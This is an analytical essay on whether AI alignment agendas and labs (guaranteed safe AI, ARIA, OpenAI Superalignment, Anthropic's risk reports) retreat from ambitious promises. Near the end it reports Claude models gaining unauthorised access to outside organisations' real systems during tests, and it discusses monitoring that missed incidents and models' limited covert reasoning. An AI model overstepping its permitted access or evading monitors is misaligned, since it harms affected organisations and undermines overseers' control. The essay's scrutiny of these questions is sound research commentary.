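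A 46 per cent increase in the odds of success raises the chance of success by less than 46 per cent. The typical Novo Nordisk application, in which about 1 per cent of the words were promotional, had an estimated 14.8 per cent chance. If the share were 2 per cent, or about 29 more promotional words in an application of average length, the chance would be about 20 per cent.

Reviewers may be responding to the words, or applicants with better projects may write about them more enthusiastically. Peng and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. Applications with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of innovation, and the resulting papers appeared in journals with higher citation rates. However, the innovation score didn't predict funding at Novo Nordisk, so it can't explain why these applications did better. The journal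 results don't settle the question either, because promotional language may help papers too. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, by Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, reports the association in its title based on over 130,000 abstracts from *PNAS*, *Science* and *Nature*.

Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment, using a language model instead of reviewers. They replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and had the model rate how positive the text sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, the model rated about nine in ten of the American applications as less positive. This confirms that promotional words sound positive, but not that reviewers fund applications because of them, and Peng and colleagues called for direct tests of cause and effect.

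Later studies haven't settled the question. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same association between promotional language and funding in 11,535 biomedical applications to the NIH and Novo Nordisk, but it reused earlier data, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Younger applicants used more promotional words than the oldest (1.2 against 0.8 per cent), and applicants who asked for the most money used more than those who asked for the least.

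A randomised trial would be better evidence. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell describe one that was still under way in January 2025. By then, 36 chiropractic students had rated research abstracts, some of which contained added phrases such as "carefully designed". The phrases had no significant effect on the ratings. But the trial was small, and students rating abstracts are unlike a panel deciding which of many applications to fund.

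Funders may also be encouraging promotional language. *How Scientists Are 'Hyping' Their Research Proposals* (Asian Scientist, 2024) reports that Millar's team found promotional words had become more common in the NIH's own calls for applications, and suggested that applicants were partly following the agency's lead. The NIH also tells applicants that reviewers will score the "significance" and "innovation" of their projects, so applicants who write "significant" and "innovative" may just be responding to those criteria.

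None of these studies measured how much applicants promised, or whether they later promised less. Counting promotional words doesn't show how much a proposal promises. The institute's promise to verify superhuman AI contains none of the 139 words, while a modest proposal for "a rigorous, innovative and timely study of four small models" contains three. So even if promotional words do win grants, it doesn't follow that motte-and-bailey shifts do.

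### What alignment funders ask for

Charitable donors, governments, investors and AI companies fund alignment research. The British research agency ARIA, for instance, has backed guaranteed safe AI, and in 2023 OpenAI recruited researchers to a "Superalignment" team that aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. An investor needs to know how a company will make money, whereas a donor worried about catastrophe needs to know how a project would reduce that risk.

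The donor's question is reasonable, but it encourages ambitious answers, because a modest one is unlikely to win a large grant. A funder could also ask how likely the applicant thinks full success is, and what the money would produce if the project fell short of that. The funder can't easily verify these answers either, so an applicant who exaggerates the benefit can exaggerate the probability too. Applicants would find it harder to exaggerate a promise that the funder can check before the grant ends, such as finding goals that an outside team has planted in a model.

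Some funders back projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few will succeed spectacularly. This approach, often called hits-based giving, can make sense when the possible benefit is large enough. But it makes ambitious claims harder to judge, because the funder expects good and bad projects alike to go a long time without results.

### What did Conjecture tell its investors?

Conjecture is a London company founded in late 2021 to do alignment research for profit. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and also sought money from donors connected to effective altruism. In 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment alleging, among other things, that the company had presented itself as much more focused on products to venture capitalists than to people in AI safety.

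The critics said this came from several sources, who had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. They didn't name the sources or publish any pitch, citing confidentiality. In later comments they narrowed the allegation. They were accusing Conjecture of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding its interest in alignment.

Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, saying it obscured the details of private conversations too much for them to respond properly. Their published reply didn't specifically address the allegation about investors. They said most of the material came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder, and about 15 people who recommended grants for it, and offered to publish those discussions if the other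 participants agreed. The critics answered that over 90 per cent of their assessment was based on public information and their own impressions, and that the allegation about investors hadn't come from those discussions.

One commenter, who had talked to current and former Conjecture staff, gave a different account. As far as this person knew, every investor understood that the company's purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk, and products were part of the plan. The commenter hadn't spoken to the investors either, and concluded that the sources conflicted and an outsider couldn't tell which were right. Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists mainly want profit, but that is weak evidence of what Conjecture told them.

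The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the allegation is true. Even if it is, telling different audiences different things isn't a motte-and-bailey shift without a retreat under challenge, which nobody alleged. A company that sells products to pay for research could also honestly emphasize the products to one audience and the research to another, unless it gave them incompatible answers about which it would put first if it had to choose.

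The critics also complained about vagueness. Conjecture's new agenda, cognitive emulation, aimed to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow. The critics found it hard to evaluate because the company withheld details under a policy of not publishing information that might help others build dangerous AI. They suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers, who could check the agenda without making them public.

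Ambition also didn't reliably attract money from the safety community. According to the critics, Conjecture had largely failed to raise funds from prominent donors connected to effective altruism and received much less than it asked for. Some commenters thought the critics were too hard on the company's early results, since it was openly looking for a rare success. The critics accepted that promising researchers need time, but thought $10 million and a team of about twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone.

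The dispute also showed that people can hold criticism of an employer to a higher standard than praise. The critics advised most people to work elsewhere. The commenter who had spoken to Conjecture's staff initially argued that such advice needs very strong evidence. Another replied that nobody would object if someone publicly recommended the company as a great place to work without giving reasons. The first commenter then agreed that advice against an employer shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than advice in favour. If most readers share that commenter's initial view, an ambitious job advert will face less scrutiny than a warning about it.

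Conjecture's reply also proposed that every AI organisation answer a standard questionnaire about its plans. If the answers were public, investors, donors and recruits would all see the same ones. Farrell and Gibbons's model suggests that this would help most with questions where those audiences want opposite answers, such as whether products or safety research come first. It would help less with a question like "How much of the alignment problem will your work solve?", because all of them would like a large answer.

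## Did "guaranteed safe AI" retreat from its original promise?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, so that it provably meets requirements set by humans. They gave two versions of their main claim on the first page, calling this approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle and "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" in the abstract.

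The abstract's claim is much weaker than the subtitle's. Suppose another method, without proofs, would keep AGI under control with a probability of 99 per cent. The subtitle would be false, because there would be a second path to controllable AGI, but the abstract would still be true, because 99 per cent isn't a guarantee. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the abstract is true almost by definition. It is a reason to abandon the other method only if a 1 per cent risk is unacceptable. With human extinction at stake, that risk may well be unacceptable, but this needs a separate argument.

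Tegmark and Omohundro used both versions in the rest of the paper. They called their approach "likely the *only* way to avoid existential risk", and a page later said that it may be the only guaranteed solution. To argue for resources, they noted that the world economy produces about $105 trillion a year and asked whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The stronger version supports this request, because few governments would spend anything like that on one of several workable methods.

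Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for the stronger version starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reasoned that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events can violate it, and a hostile AGI may find and use that sequence. This shows that a proof exists for any perfectly safe system, but not that anyone has to find it. They conceded that infrastructure could in theory be safe even if no one had found a proof, but replied that people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fake. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it supports the claim in the paper's abstract better than the one in its subtitle.

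In Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, given soon after the paper, "provable" meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. The example was much smaller, a network that Tegmark and a colleague had trained to add binary numbers. They had automatically turned what it learned into ordinary code and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark then proposed outlawing AGI without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared this with the rules on a drug's side effects. Drug companies measure side effects in trials and don't derive them from physics, so Tegmark had moved to a much weaker standard within one sentence, although nobody had objected to the stronger one.

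### What counts as a guarantee

Eight months after their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors of a broader one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped several existing proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI (GSAI). Each proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
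- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks the AI or its output against the specification, using the world model, and produces a guarantee that others can audit

Suppose an AI plans the output of a country's power stations. The world model describes how demand and supply may change over the next hour. The specification requires the chance of a blackout to stay below one in 10,000. The AI proposes a plan, and the verifier approves it only with a proof that it meets this limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI came up with the plan.

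Dalrymple and colleagues ranked ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects | 5: no model needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
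| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a test that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Guaranteed" can therefore mean very different things. A verifier must reach level 8 to give what the paper calls strong guarantees, but the formal definition also allows an "asymptotic" guarantee, which becomes reliable only as computing power grows without limit. Even a strong verifier may prove only something narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and with AI chips that work only in permitted places. They also proposed more ambitious strategies for solving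 the AI safety problem "in general", including for systems more intelligent than humans. Their eight examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is also inconsistent about whether GSAI is necessary. The abstract promises an argument for its "necessity", but the concluding section says it "may be necessary", as part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. The body says GSAI "may not be the only route" to a quantitative guarantee.

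That last remark retreats very little from "the only path". The other route it refers to is using interpretability to turn an AI's learned behaviour into a readable form, and then proving that it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro had already included this in their single path. The 2024 paper lists their paper as a central example of GSAI and mentions no corrections to it.

### A proof about a model

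The most common objection, that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world, is older than GSAI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible and pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

Andrew Dickson made the objection at length after the 2024 paper appeared. One example was the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on a Mars mission.

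Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving an AI safe according to a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it among the field's methods, but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim" for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already put a number on this gap, in a footnote. Suppose that at each step the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. If the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, then in the real world it is safe with a probability of at least

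(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the plan is at least 99 per cent safe over 100 steps, but the guarantee falls to 37 per cent over 10,000 steps. Keeping it at 99 per cent over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. Even a flawless proof can therefore give a weak guarantee. The objection also still applies to ε itself, because nobody can prove its value. Someone has to estimate it from evidence, and doubts about such evidence were the reason for wanting proofs.

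The fullest reply to the critics came from Nora Ammann, a contributing author of the 2024 paper who by then worked on a GSAI programme at the British research agency ARIA. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) agreed that every guarantee is about a model, but argued that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, anything that follows from it is also true, even though the model never gives the exact temperature. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation. It covers everything that can happen and some things that can't, so a plan that is safe in all those cases is safe in reality. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson had said GSAI would require.

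Dickson had accused GSAI's advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. The accusation fits Tegmark's talk, but not the definition in the 2024 paper. Ammann could fairly answer that some guarantees fall between certainty and a rough estimate, such as a proof that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating.

Ammann's third point was that engineers can add a monitor and a simple backup controller. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next step or two. Shorter proofs help because the monitor can detect between steps that the world model is wrong. They don't reduce the total risk by themselves, since the system still goes through all 10,000 steps. The guarantee depends on the world model, so monitoring is useful as a check on that model, although Hatfield-Dodds thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

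A more serious weakness of over-approximation is that a model can be sound but too loose to be useful. A correct upper bound of 1,000 degrees, for example, doesn't help with equipment that fails at 60. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone can feasibly build models that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to model the world in all its complexity, because they can design systems to be easy to verify, much as chip makers follow design rules. That works for a chip or a firewall, but it is much less useful when the AI's output acts on people, who weren't designed to be easy to verify.

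Ammann also said she was defending the claim that GSAI was "worth serious investment" given what people knew at the time, not that it would definitely succeed or solve all of AI risk. Like any claim that research is worth funding, this still depends on how likely the larger benefits are. Dalrymple and colleagues had already taken this position in their 2024 paper, which ended by asking for more attention and resources. Ammann went further on scope, writing that GSAI suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots and doesn't try to change what an advanced AI wants. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged that harmful advice from a chatbot is hard to define, but had still offered to solve the safety problem in general. Ammann presented the narrower scope as a clarification, and said that she wasn't speaking for all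 of her co-authors.

### The dispute about DNA

Critics and proponents disagreed most sharply about what Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper had promised on biological weapons. The two discussed a scenario from the non-profit Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus. With provably safe infrastructure, they wrote, "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety", and AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

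Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine would have to prove that DNA couldn't hurt anyone. That would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does. Omohundro replied that they had certainly not proposed an automatic way to judge which DNA is safe. They had assumed a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and the machine would only have to prove that it couldn't make any others.

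The list is far more feasible, but it leaves the difficult biology to the board. It fits what the 2023 paper says about synthesis machines, but not so well the sentence about design AI, because a new design wouldn't be on any list.

The 2024 paper, though, came out before Hatfield-Dodds's talk and already mentions synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, so Omohundro didn't invent the narrower idea to escape the criticism. But the paper also describes a more ambitious system, in which an AI uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit.

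Ammann defended a version of the ambitious system. She argued that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She accepted that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and that her larger plan for biological defence was beyond current capabilities. A critic of "the GSAI proposal on DNA" could therefore mean either of two proposals, and may get an answer from someone who supports the other.

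### ARIA's £59 million programme

ARIA has put £59 million into the agenda through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, a few months before the GSAI paper appeared. Advanced AI would help people build a "gatekeeper" that would let another AI act only within agreed safety limits.

Dalrymple's programme would aim for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. It would also try to show that experts could share a language for models and proofs, that AI could help write the models and train controllers that pass verification, and that a working system could be economically valuable. Dalrymple said that showing any one of these three things would make the programme worthwhile, and that showing all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

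He also described what he called "our most aspirational theory of change", in which scientists around the world might come to agree that verified AI could defend humanity against rogue AI within 15 years, while still delivering more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Rival developers might then each find it in their own interest to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems. The thesis therefore includes both modest and ambitious claims, and readers can tell which is which.

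The wording of the guarantee was less consistent. Dalrymple's thesis was subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety", but one of its sample specifications would allow an AI a just under one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody. Another copy with the same version number is subtitled "Constructing safety by design". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the gatekeeper as "acting as a safety guarantee". The Next Web's press report, *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024), described the guarantee as probabilistic.

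In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, shortly before a round of applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He said that many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway, and that he had thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. The programme would instead expand its mathematical tools, and might demonstrate them by building a formally verified firewall. ARIA introduced the interview by saying that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged.

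ARIA also later moved the programme's applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to an update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA wrote that progress in AI had shown to be false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally dangerous AI without one.

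By the end of April 2026 Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann, as ARIA (2026) reported. Ammann's thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, came out in May. She described it as a full account of the "new programme vision", linked to the original thesis, and named two changes:

- Because AI had progressed so quickly, £18 million that ARIA had set aside for machine learning, about 30 per cent of the budget, would go to the mathematical tools.
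- Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The second change removes the most ambitious part of the 2024 thesis, because the hope that rival developers would cooperate depended on that agreement. Ammann referred readers to the November 2025 interview for more about both changes, but it covers only the speed of AI progress and doesn't mention the prospects for agreement. The public record therefore doesn't show when or why ARIA reached its second conclusion.

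The new thesis is still ambitious, but its goal is now to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems far faster than people can. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. One open question Ammann listed is whether leading AI models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The tools don't require anyone to trust an AI blindly, but she wrote that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. To that extent, the programme now depends on other alignment research succeeding.

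### Which changes were motte-and-bailey shifts?

Hatfield-Dodds has come close to calling GSAI a motte-and-bailey. When its advocates discuss whether it is feasible, Hatfield-Dodds complained in answer to Ammann, they say that it suits well-understood, closed domains. When they argue that it is important, they say that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. Hatfield-Dodds added that the two claims often come from different advocates, which matters for the first of the four conditions:

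| Statement | Did one speaker make both claims? | Did the ambitious claim help win support? | Did the modest claim come out under challenge? | Did the ambitious claim return unrevised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Yes | Yes, it backs a request for resources | No, both are in the same paper | Not applicable |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes, it backs a request for resources | No, both are in the same paper | Not applicable |
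| Omohundro's replies to critics | Yes | Possibly, since they urge more people to join the work | Yes | Yes, in the replies themselves |
| Ammann's reply, 2025 | Partly, as one of 17 authors in 2024 | Yes, in the 2024 paper | Yes | Not in her later thesis |
| ARIA's pivot, 2025 | Yes, as an organisation | Yes, it helped justify the programme | No, ARIA cites AI progress | No |
| Ammann's thesis, 2026 | Yes, on behalf of ARIA | Yes, it helped justify the programme | No, ARIA cites changed circumstances | No |

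ARIA revised the programme mostly in the open. It announced what it had cancelled, gave reasons, said how much money it had moved and kept the old thesis online. It also doesn't seem to have returned to the old promise where doing so would be most useful. On a 2026 page for applicants to MATS, a research training programme, Ammann describes Safeguarded AI as building a mathematical toolkit for verified software, microelectronics and control systems.

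Much of the apparent shifting elsewhere comes from different authors making different claims. It was Tegmark and Omohundro, not Ammann, who wrote "the only path". Ammann was right about the 2024 definition when she wrote that GSAI doesn't promise "100% safety" and that some critics had misunderstood it. But those critics had read Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably, and Ammann can't retract a claim that those two made.

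Omohundro's replies come closest to a real retreat. In one, Omohundro denied claiming that formal methods could guarantee any desired property. The claim was only that a system which really is safe has a proof of its safety, and that writing the proof down has benefits "if it is practical". Almost nobody would dispute that. Yet Omohundro also insists in the same reply that the general approach is "not optional", which restates the subtitle of the 2023 paper.

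However, Omohundro repeated the ambitious claim to critics instead of dropping it. He also defended it by arguing that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. This engineering claim doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem, and critics can dispute it directly. His replies therefore look more like a weak argument for the ambitious claim than a retreat from it.

ARIA's use of the word "vision" is also ambiguous. In November 2025 it said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, but six months later the programme had a new vision. When Dalrymple handed over to Ammann, ARIA said that the "core mission" of building a mathematical toolkit remained the same. The toolkit was in the 2024 thesis, but as a means of showing that gatekeepers could be a "universal solution" for many uses of AI. Little has changed if the vision was always the toolkit, but if it was a world that agrees to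 keep superhuman AI behind gatekeepers, ARIA has largely stopped pursuing it. ARIA never said which it meant in November 2025, so nobody can tell whether its conviction was unchanged.

The agenda's name causes a similar problem, because proponents make the ambitious claim whenever they use it, even if they state every limit in the text. One researcher who works on GSAI sees it as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and remarked that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

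## What have AI labs promised about alignment, and what do they defend now?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which set a deadline of July 2027.

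The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. First, the team needed a way to trust this AI researcher. It would train the AI partly on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to assess the results. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

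OpenAI put most of its caveats in the same text. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success wasn't guaranteed. In a footnote, it set itself the demanding test of convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. If it fell short of very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help people plan. These caveats are honest hedges by the standard used for *Positive Alignment*.

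But in the announcement's opening lines, OpenAI promised to solve "this problem" within four years and did not mention "core technical challenges". It also sounded more confident when appealing to recruits than in its caveats. It told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that the problem was "tractable" and that "this is your time to make the switch!" OpenAI said it was optimistic but gave no probability, so a recruit could have put the chance of success at 30 per cent or 90 per cent.

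### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Within weeks of the pledge, Liron Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* shortened it to 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute resources. Shapira was criticizing OpenAI, so hedge drift can also come from a company's critics.

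The lost words make a large difference. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and OpenAI's total computing power then doubled every year. Over four years, it could do 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units of work.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for superalignment | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 300 | 20% |
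| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 1.3% |

The team itself didn't know which reading was right. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that someone familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant either of the last two rows, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. On that last reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise.

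The pledge was also unclear about who would receive the computing power. OpenAI committed it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so the company could have counted work done elsewhere in the company towards the pledge. Kahn doesn't report OpenAI making this defence, and OpenAI didn't respond to his requests for comment.

His half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 amount. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive,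 Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

### A goal that nobody withdrew

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 other members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described a different approach, which Kahn summarises as far more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe.

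Altman and Brockman were open about the change of approach, but the passages Kahn quotes mention neither the deadline nor the computing pledge. OpenAI's announcement also has no note saying that the team no longer exists or that the goal has changed. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, by contrast, said when they announced their turn to pragmatic interpretability that it was a change of aim.

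OpenAI meets the first two of the four conditions for a motte-and-bailey shift, since one company made the claim and used it to recruit. It doesn't meet the third, because Altman and Brockman didn't answer Leike by saying that OpenAI had only ever meant to make some progress on alignment. OpenAI seems to have let the goal lapse without keeping its promise or withdrawing it, and a critic can say so without alleging a motte-and-bailey.

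OpenAI's deadline hasn't passed, but with ten months left, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers had no agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems would resist human control or try to take over. Without such a test, it would be hard to convince the research community that the problem is solved, which is OpenAI's own standard for success.

### Is the risk low because the models are safe, or because they are weak?

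Anthropic's main public claims about alignment concern its existing models. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

The company now publishes such assessments regularly. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) began its argument on sabotage with experience from earlier models and the incentives in training, then turned to the results of alignment tests. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", then makes its claims about misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating also changed from "very low" to "low".

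In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the August argument claim by claim. The evidence for the first claim is that the models are bad at disguising what they do and at reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic concluded that its claims together implied a very low risk, but rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. It also acknowledged that if the first claim were false, many of the others would fail. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

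METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't sure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

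Two people who agree that the risk is low can therefore expect very different things from the next model. Anthropic's argument multiplies three quantities: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose the worst possible harm is 100 units, and compare two made-up cases:

| | Probability of misalignment | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented | Expected harm |
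|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, doubtful training | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Strong model, good training | 1% | 50 | 20% | 0.1 |

Expected harm is the same in both cases today. If the next model in each case could do the full 100 units of harm, expected harm would rise to 10 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A low rating that depends on weak models needs a new argument whenever the models improve.

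This difference is mostly between Anthropic and METR, so it isn't a shift by Anthropic. Anthropic began its own August argument with its models' limited capabilities, two months before the review, and had listed capabilities as a reason in 2025. It would be a shift if Anthropic told the public that its training makes its models safe, but told critics only that the models are too weak to do much damage.

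Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

### What the monitoring missed

Anthropic's account of some incidents supports METR's doubts about monitoring. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million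 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice a model going wrong, when it noticed these incidents only after similar trouble at OpenAI prompted a review. It's a fair question about the part of the argument that relies on detection. The wider search gives some reassurance about the past, although Anthropic carried it out months after the first incidents. It gives less reassurance that Anthropic would catch the next incident in time to stop it.

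METR also separated a conclusion from its support when it reviewed another part of the risk reports, on AI automating research and development. METR (2026) decided in May that the February report hadn't adequately supported its rating of the risk as "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

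METR had much more access for the November review, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to take the basis for the low rating largely on trust.

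### Changing a commitment in public

Anthropic has revised some claims openly. In April 2026 it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it added a dated list of corrections to the document. In one, it narrowed a claim by explaining that certain paragraphs were about future failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks.

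Anthropic made a larger revision to its safety policy. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and summarises him as saying the change was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting a Californian AI law and delaying a model.

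Anthropic revised its policy openly, publishing the new version and defending it as new, but that doesn't settle whether the revision was justified. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it binds a company when stopping is expensive, and "flexibility" means that the promise no longer does so. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes accepts large costs, but a company can do that without being committed to doing it.

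Calvin also brought up a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. This shift from a reassuring claim to a more worrying one is the opposite of a motte-and-bailey.

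### Muddling through

Some agenda statements indicate how much confidence readers should place in them. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's alignment researchers, describes a plan for early AI systems that are about as capable as human experts. Developers would train such a model and then audit it in several largely independent ways. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage and train again. After release, they would keep watching for anything the audits had missed.

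The plan rests on two stated hypotheses: that developers will fairly soon reach a model that shows no more warning signs, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. Anthropic says it isn't certain of either. It expects to "muddle through" and admits that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. It also expects both hypotheses to start failing once AI systems reason much better than people.

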